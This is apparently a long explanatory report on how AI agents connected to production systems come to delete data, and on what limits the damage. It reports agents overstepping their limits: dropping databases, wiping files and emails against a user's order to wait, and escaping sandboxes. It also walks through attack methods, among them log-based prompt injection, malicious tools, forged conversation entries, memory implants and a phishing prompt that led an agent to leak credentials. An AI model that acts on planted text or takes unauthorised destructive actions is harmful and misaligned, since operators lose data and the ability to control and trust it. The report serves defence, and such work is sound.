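# How one compromised AI agent context can delete production data, and what limits the damage

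## What an AI agent can do in a live system

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and runs tool calls in a loop until it judges its task done. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software lets the model run, such as a web search, a file edit, a shell command or a database query. Companies now connect agents to production, the live systems and data that their customers depend on. Staging, by contrast, is a copy used for testing. In production, agents work through support tickets, change settings and repair faults. Some of the tools they need for this can also perform destructive actions, which delete or overwrite data or infrastructure, sometimes permanently. An agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

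*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The share of those tools that take actions is rising.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text. For it to delete a file, other software has to do the deleting. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, sets out the division of labour, and most agents follow roughly these steps:

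1. The software around the model (engineers call it the harness) sends the model a text containing the operator's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes.
2. The model answers with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for instance a query tool and a line of SQL, the language of database commands.
3. The harness runs the call. If the call goes to another system, the harness presents a credential: a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of permission.
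4. The harness adds the result to the text and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model answers without asking for a tool.

The context is all the text the model sees in one session. In OpenAI's coding agent, each round adds the latest tool output to the context, and one user message can trigger hundreds of tool calls (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). When the context gets too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction.

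The model's only information about a database is the text the database returns. If the context describes a production server as a test server, the model will keep treating it as one unless it happens to run a tool that reveals the mistake.

Instructions and tool results also share the same context. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but such a label only influences the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text where a model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction.

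### What the database can check

Suppose the model asks for `DROP TABLE orders`, the SQL command that removes a table and everything in it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, only the table's owner, the owner of its schema (the group of tables it belongs to) or a superuser can do this, according to the manual page *DROP TABLE*. PostgreSQL checks the role behind the connection, so it permits the command if the harness logged in with the owner's credential. The ticket, log lines and earlier tool results that led the model to the command stay in the harness, and a database couldn't judge them anyway.

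Surapani and colleagues describe the missing information with two graphs. One traces authority from the human who delegated a task to the tool that carries it out. The other traces where each piece of text in the context came from. A sound decision about a tool call needs both, because the operator's instruction and a stranger's web page can lead to the same command. The database receives only the last link of the authority graph and no information about where the text came from.

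Cloud providers can narrow this gap a little. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs MCP servers that mark each request as coming through an agent's tools, so customers can set stricter rules for agents than for people. But the mark doesn't show why the agent made the request, and requests that an agent sends directly to the cloud service from a shell don't carry it.

The harness is in a better position to check because it holds the whole context, but by default it often doesn't. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools or actions a model can use, but none checks by default whether the operator would allow the specific values in a call. In a demonstration on LangChain with a mock payment system, nothing blocked a model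 output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add the missing check themselves if they know it is missing.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and it is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing data was lost. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources,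 its own permissions and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using.

Current writers on agents use "confused deputy" in a strict and a loose sense. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the strict sense, in which a user isn't permitted to access a resource, the agent is, and the agent accesses it at the user's request. For example, an employee with no right to see salaries asks the agent for them and gets them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires only that injected text steer an agent with legitimate authority towards an attacker's goal. Neither definition covers an agent that acts on a merely outdated log entry, since nobody is borrowing the agent's authority. In all of these cases, the database receives a valid command from a valid role.

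Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit writing to it. The compiler then had to use the user's own authority to write the user's output. David C doubts that a similar solution exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", and tells designers to assume an attacker could do as much damage through the agent as by controlling its tools directly. His argument is about the model, so software outside the model can still limit what those tools can do.

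The logs don't help much afterwards either. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) notes that when a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows a successful, authorised call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, makes the same point with an example in which an attacker uses a purchasing agent to approve payments. The records look legitimate, which delays discovery.

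### Compromised contexts and rogue agents

An agent's context is compromised when it leads the agent to take harmful actions, whether because someone manipulated it or because it became wrong by accident. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported an accident from July 2026 in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

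A limit on the tool call works the same way whether the agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions, so it makes sense to treat the two causes together. AWS advises its customers to assume that an agent can use every permission it holds. Its examples include an agent that hallucinates that production files are temporary and one that follows an outsider's instructions. Mellafe Zuvic likewise argues that a check at the moment of the call doesn't depend on explaining why the model made it. The one practical difference is that an attacker can try again and aim for the most valuable table.

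A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its operator authorised, whatever its intent. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives an update agent write access across its file systems, and an insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, though the company never meant to authorise that, and the deletion can be explained without a hidden goal.

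An agent can also bypass its restrictions when nothing in its context is false. Anthropic has observed Claude models escaping a sandbox (an enclosed environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach) to finish a task. It finds that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions, including restrictions nobody thought to write down.

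### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Engineers call the potential damage the blast radius, which covers everything an agent could damage with the access it has, whatever it intends. Anthropic says training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the blast radius grows as models become more capable and get more access. For example, Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. It wrote in May 2026 that it would have refused outright to do this a year earlier.

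Guidance published the same month by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners gives the opposite advice. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never grant them broad or unrestricted access. Anthropic's enthusiasm should be partly discounted because it sells agents, and giving an agent access to an internal service is different from giving it access to a customer database. Still, Anthropic's case for access depends on limiting the damage an agent can do rather than on the agent being reliable, and the agencies agree that this damage should be limited.

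An invented example shows why likelihood and damage call for different work. An online shop runs an operations agent for 500 sessions a day. The agent reads tickets and logs, and it can query and change the shop's order database, which holds 2 terabytes in 40 million rows and gains 6,000 orders an hour. Suppose one session in 100,000 ends in a destructive action (this rate is invented too). The shop runs 182,500 sessions a year, so it should expect about 1.8 destructive actions a year. If sessions fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one is

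1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^182,500 ≈ 84%.

To get that below 1% by making the agent more reliable, the shop would need a failure rate of about one in 18 million sessions. At 500 sessions a day, it would take a century to run that many. Removing the agent's permission to drop tables instead limits the damage a failure can do. An engineer can test this in a minute by logging in to a copy of the database with the agent's credential and trying to drop a table.

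Most research has focused on the likelihood that an agent is compromised. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection, while four papers (4.7%) dealt with the layer where the agent acts. The balance may have shifted since. For example, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that tries to block the harmful operation inside the operating system, after the model has already gone wrong.

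### One session at the invented shop

In this invented session, the shop uses PostgreSQL, and the agent logs in as the owner of the tables because that role was available when someone set the agent up.

1. A monitoring system opens a ticket: the order database's disk is 91% full. The harness starts a session with the operator's instructions, the ticket and the tool list. The credential already permits everything that follows. Under a role that didn't own the tables, the agent could not drop one whatever it went on to read, although it might still delete rows.
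2. The agent searches the logs and finds a line from last week stating that a migration has copied all rows to `orders_new` and that `orders` is no longer in use. This is true of staging. The shop collects staging and production logs in one stream, without labels. Labels might have prevented the error, and so might a rule that no session can delete anything on the strength of log text alone.
3. The agent lists the production tables by size. `orders` is the largest. `orders_new` exists too, because a developer created it, empty, ahead of the real migration. The agent doesn't count its rows. One query would have exposed the mistake, but only the model's own diligence could have prompted it.
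4. The model requests `DROP TABLE orders`, and the harness sends the command. An approval step could have stopped it here, provided that the person approving saw the table's row count and not just the agent's explanation.
5. PostgreSQL accepts the role but refuses the command, because other tables refer to `orders`. To override this the command must include the word `CASCADE`, and the error message mentions the option. The message joins the context like any other tool result, and the model sends the command again with `CASCADE`. The table is gone within seconds. Had the shop set up soft delete, which marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set period, an engineer could have brought the table back.
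6. Checkout starts to fail, at a cost of about 100 orders a minute. The agent looks at the disk, finds plenty of free space and closes the ticket as solved. An alarm on dropped tables would come too late for `orders`. It could still halt the session before the agent turned to the next large thing on the disk.
7. An engineer looks for a backup. If the agent's credential reached the backups as well, they may have gone in the same clean-up. If a copy from twelve hours earlier survives, it lacks 72,000 orders.

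The same session could begin with an attack. A customer types the sentence about the migration into the delivery-notes field at checkout, and the shop's software copies the field into its logs. The session is the same from step 3 onwards, and the database logs the same two commands from the same role.

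## How an agent's context goes wrong

In the invented shop's session, one false sentence about a finished migration led the agent to drop the order table. A customer could have planted that sentence, or the shop's own staging system could have logged it. Either way, an investigator would probably start with the transcript, the stored record of the session's messages and tool calls. Some causes are easy to spot there, others leave a transcript that reads like competent work, and a few don't show up in it at all.

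### Instructions and evidence in one text

Role labels can make a model give less weight to text from files and web pages, but the model can't ignore that text because the agent needs it to do its job. For example, an agent investigating a full disk has to use the logs to decide what to do next.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe three ways in which untrusted data can do harm:

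- Attribution confusion: the agent takes text inside the data for an instruction from its user. Asked to summarise an email, it obeys an order in the email to forward files.
- Data flow violation: the agent makes a call that fits the task but puts the wrong data into it. It might write to a file that it should only have read.
- Judgment manipulation: the data contain no instruction, but they change what the agent decides. A paper that praises itself as the best in its field may get a better review from a reviewing agent.

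For judgment, Qu and colleagues give a formal condition. Let q be the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. An attacker adds text δ that doesn't change the right answer. The agent passes if, for every such δ,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

In the shop, q is the request to free disk space, d is the logs, and δ is the customer's sentence about the migration. The right answer stays the same, since checkout still uses the `orders` table. But no person or model could tell from the logs alone that the sentence is false. The agent can meet the condition only by checking the claim against something the customer can't write to, such as the number of rows in `orders_new`. A filter for planted instructions won't help, because the sentence doesn't contain any.

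When an agent has obeyed a planted instruction, the transcript usually contains the instruction inside a tool result, followed by a tool call that has little to do with the user's request. After judgment manipulation, the call fits the request. The transcript contains a log line, a reasonable conclusion and an action that follows from it, so the investigator needs another source to find out that the log line was false.

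### Files, tickets and tools

An operations agent works from documents that many people can write to. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists tickets, runbooks (written procedures for known faults), on-call notes, reviews of past incidents and chat transcripts, and concludes that none of them should directly authorise a privileged action. Runbooks are especially difficult to restrict this way because the operator wants the agent to follow them, so anyone who can edit a runbook can instruct the agent. The agent's transcript will show it following company procedure, so an investigator would have to check the runbook's edit history.

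Coding agents have the same problem with the files in a repository. Anthropic points out that a company can audit the connector between an agent and GitHub, a site that hosts code, and still load a poisoned README file through it. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin on two coding assistants, describes prompt injection through malicious files. The assistants could run commands such as `find` and `grep` without asking first. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete the ones it finds. In some cases invisible control characters could disguise the commands, so someone reading the transcript on a screen might see nothing odd and would need to inspect the raw characters.

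An attacker's command can run when a user opens a folder, before the model has read anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the simplest case, a repository contained a settings file that defined a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically. Claude Code loaded the file and ran the command at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic now delays loading the file until the user has agreed. The transcript of such an attack would be blank because the model took no part in it.

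A tool from an unknown developer can inject instructions into the agent's context through its description and results, and its code runs on the user's machine. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that a tool can't normally see the user's request but does inherit the agent's access to files, including the agent's memory and stored credentials. They list 13 malicious behaviours, including deleting local files and inserting false records into the agent's memory. They had coding models write working malicious tools for 1.3 to 3.3 cents each, and existing scanners were poor at detecting them.

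Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public library for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The add-ons stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, so the case is evidence that bad tools get in easily, but not that they delete data. A harmless tool can also become malicious later, because the owner of a remotely hosted tool can change it after the customer has approved it. In the transcript, a call to a malicious tool looks ordinary and shows whatever result the tool's author chose to return. If the tool deleted files, only the operating system's records would show it.

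### Logs and other telemetry

Telemetry is the data a running system produces about itself. It consists of logs, measurements such as request rates, and traces that follow one request through several services. Operations agents depend on it, and researchers had mostly assumed that it was trustworthy. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), showed that an outsider can write to it. Their attacker has no account on the target system and doesn't know which model it uses. The attack goes roughly like this:

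1. The attacker scans the target's public website to learn what software it runs and which inputs it accepts.
2. The attacker writes a short text that names a plausible cause for a fault and recommends a harmful repair.
3. The attacker sends faulty requests with this text in a field that the application is likely to copy into its error log, such as the header that tells a site which page the visitor came from.
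4. More faulty requests, 100 in the paper's example, set off an alert about the number of errors. The alert starts the agent.
5. The agent searches the logs for a cause, finds the text and adopts the repair. In the example it replaces the database software with an old version that has a known security hole, which the attacker then uses.

Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, because the text offers the agent a quick way to finish its task. Enforcing a strict log format, the usual protection against forged entries, fails here because the entries are well formed. Human review may not help either, since the attacker picks a repair that looks like a common one. In tests by RSAC, where several of the researchers work, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on average, though against models from 2025. These experiments aimed to make systems insecure rather than delete them.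 I see no step that would have to change if the recommended repair were to drop a table, though the model might be more likely to reject a destructive repair.

More accurate logging doesn't solve the problem. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) uses cloud storage to explain why. Whoever uploads or requests a file chooses the name that gets logged, and the visitor's software writes its own description. A provider that records these strings exactly passes the attacker's words to every later reader of the log. Decoys, which are fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, make the problem worse if they accept uploads, because an attacker can write text there and expect a defender to read it.

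An attacker can exploit an agent that has no tools. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers a model that only sorts security events and writes summaries for human analysts. An attacker who plants text in the logs can get the model to label an attack as harmless or leave it out of the summary. If a company used one model to run its database and another to watch the logs, both would receive the attacker's text.

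An attacker can mislead an agent with numbers as well as with text. In an example from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a coding agent chooses software libraries by how often they have worked before. An attacker submits false reports that the safe libraries failed and a malicious one worked, and the agent starts to recommend the malicious one. The transcript contains only a success rate, but the data behind it can reveal the fraud, for instance when a single customer accounts for 90% of the reported failures.

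After a log-based attack in the style of Pasquini and colleagues, the transcript contains the planted text and the agent's diagnosis based on it. It doesn't show who wrote the text, so an investigator also needs the web server's record of the request. In the invented shop, the writer would be easy to identify because the delivery note belongs to an order with a name and a payment card.

### Forged messages

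The model's only record of the conversation is the text the harness sends it, so someone who can change that text can change what the user appears to have said. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the attacks that its proposed harness should withstand. The adversary it describes can't tamper with the model or the harness code but can insert fabricated entries into the conversation history. For example, an attacker could add an entry in which the user approves a deletion. This would require write access to the harness's stored sessions, or a service that accepts the history from the user's device without checking it.

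Lin and colleagues note that a guard outside the harness, like the database, receives only the tool call. If an investigator's transcript comes from the store that the attacker changed, the forged approval will look genuine, and the investigator can expose it only by comparing it with a separate copy, such as the messaging service's record of what the user sent.

An attacker without access to the store can try to imitate a message. Before the model runs, the harness joins all messages into one sequence, with markers that show where each message begins and who sent it. The attacker writes a file that includes a fake end-of-file and then a fake user message. If the software turns the imitation into real markers, the attacker's text becomes a separate user message. This version resembles SQL injection, and the software can prevent it by reserving certain tokens for the markers and never producing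 them from ordinary text. The model then receives the imitation as plain characters inside a tool result, though it may still follow the instructions in it.

If the harness saves each message as a separate record, an investigator can later recognise the imitation easily, because all of it sits inside one tool result. If the harness saves the transcript as running text, the imitation could fool the investigator too.

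### Memory that reloads

Many agents keep notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection comes back every time the agent starts if it gets into product memory, project instruction files, shared work folders or the saved state of scheduled agents. The attacker needs to succeed only once, perhaps in a session where the agent had no dangerous permissions.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the result as an agent with two policies:

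p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, and p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) otherwise.

Here a is the action, x the conversation, e the environment (such as documents the agent retrieves), m the memory, h the harness settings, and T a trigger that is either on or off. An attacker can create the malicious policy by changing m alone, leaving the model as its developer released it.

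Suppose someone plants a note in the memory of the shop's agent stating that company policy is to drop old tables after a migration without asking. Nothing happens for months. Then a log line mentions a migration, which may be real, and this triggers the note's instruction. If the shop's engineers find and remove the log line, the note will still be in the agent's memory.

The transcript of the destructive session would show the note among the material loaded at the start, where it looks like company policy. The injection itself is in the transcript of the earlier session that wrote the note. If the note is a month old, the shop has run about 15,000 sessions since then, so the right transcript would be hard to find and may already have been deleted. A memory system that stores the session number and source with each note would make the search unnecessary.

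Matsuoka found experiments that demonstrate the parts of this attack separately, but no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which a dormant implant led to mass destruction. A shared memory could also pass the note to other agents, which makes the scenario more dangerous.

### A user who pastes the attacker's prompt

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague to ask for help running something and included a ready-made prompt. The colleague fell for it. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step told Claude Code to read the file that holds the user's AWS credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

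All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds. The exercise tested theft rather than deletion, but someone who steals an administrator's cloud credentials can then delete the data without an agent. The agent's transcript would end before any damage was done.

Anthropic says the defences in its model depend on what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction. It adds that a human contractor would have done the same. That seems right to me for the credentials step, which many contractors wouldn't notice, but I'm less sure a contractor would follow an order to drop a production table.

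The transcript would show the harmful step in the user's own message, as if the employee had wanted it, and only the email would show otherwise. Anthropic also found that investigating the attack created a new entry point, because staff discussed the working prompt in the company's chat system, which some internal agents read. Anthropic added a marker string to the discussion so that it could detect if an agent picked up the prompt.

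### The Amazon Q release

In July 2025, malicious code reached customers through the Amazon Q Developer extension, an official AWS product for the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions, held by the extension's automated build system. An attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

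According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, a copy of the public vulnerability record, the code would run when the editor launched the extension and call the Amazon Q command-line agent. AWS's bulletin doesn't mention the code's purpose, but McLaughlin reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that it instructed the software to delete data from customers' computers. The attacker apparently relied on the agent, which already had the necessary access, to delete the data.

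The code contained a syntax error and couldn't run. AWS inspected it and concluded that it had changed nothing in any service or customer environment. According to McLaughlin, AWS also said that no customer lost data. Both assurances come from the company with the most to lose, but outsiders can check the syntax error. AWS published a hash (a fingerprint of the file) for version 1.84.0, so anyone who kept a copy can verify it and read the code. I know of no report of a deletion.

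AWS revoked the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution. It told customers to stop using 1.84.0 because every installed copy still contained the inert code. In the first version of its bulletin, on 23 July, AWS said that someone had attempted a "potentially unapproved code modification" and that end users were not affected. By 25 July, AWS had updated the bulletin to confirm that the code had gone out with the extension. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* adds that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose Amazon's "AI security theater". BeyondMachines blames a careless process for accepting outside contributions, while AWS blames the token.

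No control stopped this attack between the commit and the customer's computer. If the code had run, the agent's transcript would probably have started with the deletion order where the user's request normally appears, although no user had typed anything. An investigator who read only the transcript would suspect the customer and miss the evidence in the extension's source code.

### An instruction lost in compaction

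An agent's context can go wrong without an attack. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without her approval. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, quotes her explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary of the agent's context left out her instruction.

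In screenshots that Willison describes, Yue asks at 6:00 pm what the agent is doing and by 6:03 has typed three orders to stop. The agent keeps issuing commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that isn't on a keep list. Yue ran to the computer and stopped the agent there. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

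All of this rests on Yue's account and her screenshots. The screenshots are better evidence of the deletions than of their cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, may have missed something, and hadn't figured that part out yet. A leftover instruction could have contributed to the deletions.

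Compaction is still a plausible cause, because a summary can easily lose an order to wait. While the agent is only reading and listing emails, the order has no visible effect on the work. A summary that records the progress so far, including a long list of emails to delete, can therefore omit the order and still seem complete. The model then continues from a record of a half-finished clean-up, with no order to wait. If a harness reduces 200,000 tokens to 4,000 (invented but reasonable numbers), the context shrinks by 98%.

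Yue's test inbox never filled the context, so it couldn't have revealed the problem. The invented shop would miss it too if it tried its agent on a staging database with a few hundred log lines. To test for this, an engineer has to put a restriction at the start of a session, feed the agent enough text to force a compaction, and then check whether the agent still obeys the restriction.

If the harness saved the full conversation, the transcript contains Yue's instruction, and the agent appears to have defied it. But the text the model received after compaction doesn't contain the instruction, so in a transcript of that text the agent appears to have carried on with its task. An investigator needs both records, especially the compaction summary.

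After the deletions, the agent acknowledged that it had violated Yue's instructions and wrote a rule into its memory against bulk email operations without explicit approval. The rule would at least reload in the next session, but it is still only text in the context, like the instruction that was lost.

### Production in the place of a test database

The Claude Opus 5 accident did not depend on a false statement in the agent's context. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to 28 July 2026. A developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal web project and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

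The project used Prisma, a toolkit that keeps a folder of migrations, which are scripts that record each change to a database's structure. To compare two versions of the structure, Prisma can wipe a spare "shadow" database and replay the migrations in it. According to Antipov, the agent ran the comparison command, `prisma migrate diff`, and gave the live database's address as the shadow. Prisma then emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated migrations folder.

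All 22 tables were affected. The site lost its user records and reviews, 21 comparison configurations, and almost 130 entries about software tools. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared completely because the old migrations had never created them. The agent noticed within minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

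Everything known about the case comes from this developer's Reddit post. Antipov thinks the agent mistook the production database for a temporary environment. But the facts also fit a different mistake. The agent may have identified the database correctly without recognizing that Prisma wipes the shadow database. A clear label on the production database would help prevent the first mistake but not the second.

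The transcript could settle the question if it includes the model's reasoning before the call. It does show the error, since the agent gave the live database's address in the argument for the shadow database. But a reviewer would have to know Prisma to recognize the mistake. The command is called "diff", which suggests that it only compares, and the agent never wrote `DROP`. Prisma sent the destructive SQL itself, so a filter on the agent's text would have found nothing to block.

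An agent can also confuse locations in a file system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reported a case from August 2026 in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

### A folder link out of the test copy

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a copy of a software project used for testing. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

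According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 (87%) to the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds and had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something. The script also deleted files in the folder where Git, a program that records every version of a project, kept its history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere.

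This case also rests on one person's account. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* traced it to a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted, and Antipov noted that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarizes TechRadar's article, so it is not independent evidence. The mechanism is well known, though, and Anthropic warns of the same problem in its own products. A link inside a permitted folder can point outside it, so software has to work out where a path leads before checking whether the path is allowed.

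The agent identified the right folder to delete and had permission to delete it, but it lacked one fact about what was inside. A similar mistake can happen with a database. Suppose the invented shop has set its database to delete a customer's orders along with the customer's account. An agent that deletes 10,000 inactive accounts would then also delete their orders, even though its command doesn't mention the orders table.

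The transcript shows the agent writing a script and running it with one command, but the 55,550 deletions appear only in the script's log. If that log lists the paths without resolving the junctions, each one begins with the mirror's folder and looks harmless, so the investigator has to check where the junctions pointed.

### What the stored record needs to contain

The agents in these three accidents all admitted fault, but their admissions can't be relied on to explain what went wrong. A model writes an admission from the same context that led to the action, plus the evidence of damage. If an instruction has been lost from that context, or a memory note in it looks like company policy, the model cannot identify the missing instruction or the note as the cause.

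Matsuoka observes that very different compromises can produce the same series of tool calls but need different evidence to identify. The most useful thing to keep is therefore the exact text the model received at each step, though this can take a lot of storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that records hold identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the content. If each session at the invented shop has 100 steps and its context grows steadily to 400 kilobytes, saving the full context at every step would take about 10 gigabytes a day. Saving each piece of text once and listing the hashes of the pieces at every step would take about 200 megabytes a day, plus the lists.

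An engineer can use such a record to test an explanation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work on fault diagnosis in which engineers found the stage that had gone wrong, corrected it and replayed the process from there. The shop could restore the session to the moment before the agent read the line about the migration, connect it to a copy of the database, and run it 20 times with the line and 20 times without. If the agent drops the table in 15 of the runs with the line and in none of the runs without it, the line was very probably the cause. If it drops the table about equally often with and without the line, the engineers should look at the memory notes next.

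## How often agents take destructive actions

The invented shop would most like to know the share of ordinary production sessions in which an agent destroys something it shouldn't. The published figures measure related things instead. AI companies run tests that tempt a model into deleting data, replay real tasks with a new model, and let attackers try to take over a model. Researchers also collect complaints from users. The percentages range from below 0.1% to above 30%, mostly because they are shares of different things.

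### Tests that tempt the agent

A company that releases a model usually publishes a system card with it, a report on how the model did in safety tests. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes a test of destructive actions in a simulated production system:

1. The model receives a half-finished task and an order to finish it.
2. The task is hard to complete without side effects. Time is short, and no human is available to give guidance.
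3. Another model writes the tool results, so nothing real can break.
4. A run can fail in two ways. The model may take a destructive or very risky step that nobody authorised, or it may be ineffective, which means that it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution.

Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the card, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These rates combine both kinds of failure, so a model that refused every task would score 100% without deleting anything. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview did better than all earlier models on both measures, so the drop isn't only due to fewer ineffective runs.

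OpenAI has a narrower test for coding agents. Testers plant changes in the workspace that look like the user's own, and the model has to finish its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026, scored 0.83 for avoidance, against 0.88 for its predecessor GPT-5.5 and 0.73 for Luna, the smallest model in the new family. If the score is the share of runs without an overwrite, Sol overwrote the planted changes in about one run in six. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 when the work also had to be correct. Earlier models needed extra cautionary instructions to do well on this test, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company trained the new ones to do so without them.

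OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds a test in realistic workplace software for email, project management and sales. The tasks are deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. Sol made unauthorised transactions far more often, at a rate of 38.0%.

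The testers then repeated the tasks with a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user. Destructive actions fell to 0.0% for Sol and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. But the policy is text in the model's context, so compaction can remove it, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction.

OpenAI also compared its models with a rival's on its own computer-use benchmark, whose scenarios include deleting data. GPT-6 Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI used the benchmark during Astra's training, so the rival's model probably started at a disadvantage. The percentages are also relative, so they don't show how often any of the three models deleted anything.

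Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that it was aware that it was transgressing at the time, which suggests that knowing the rules better wouldn't have prevented those cases.

### Replays of real work

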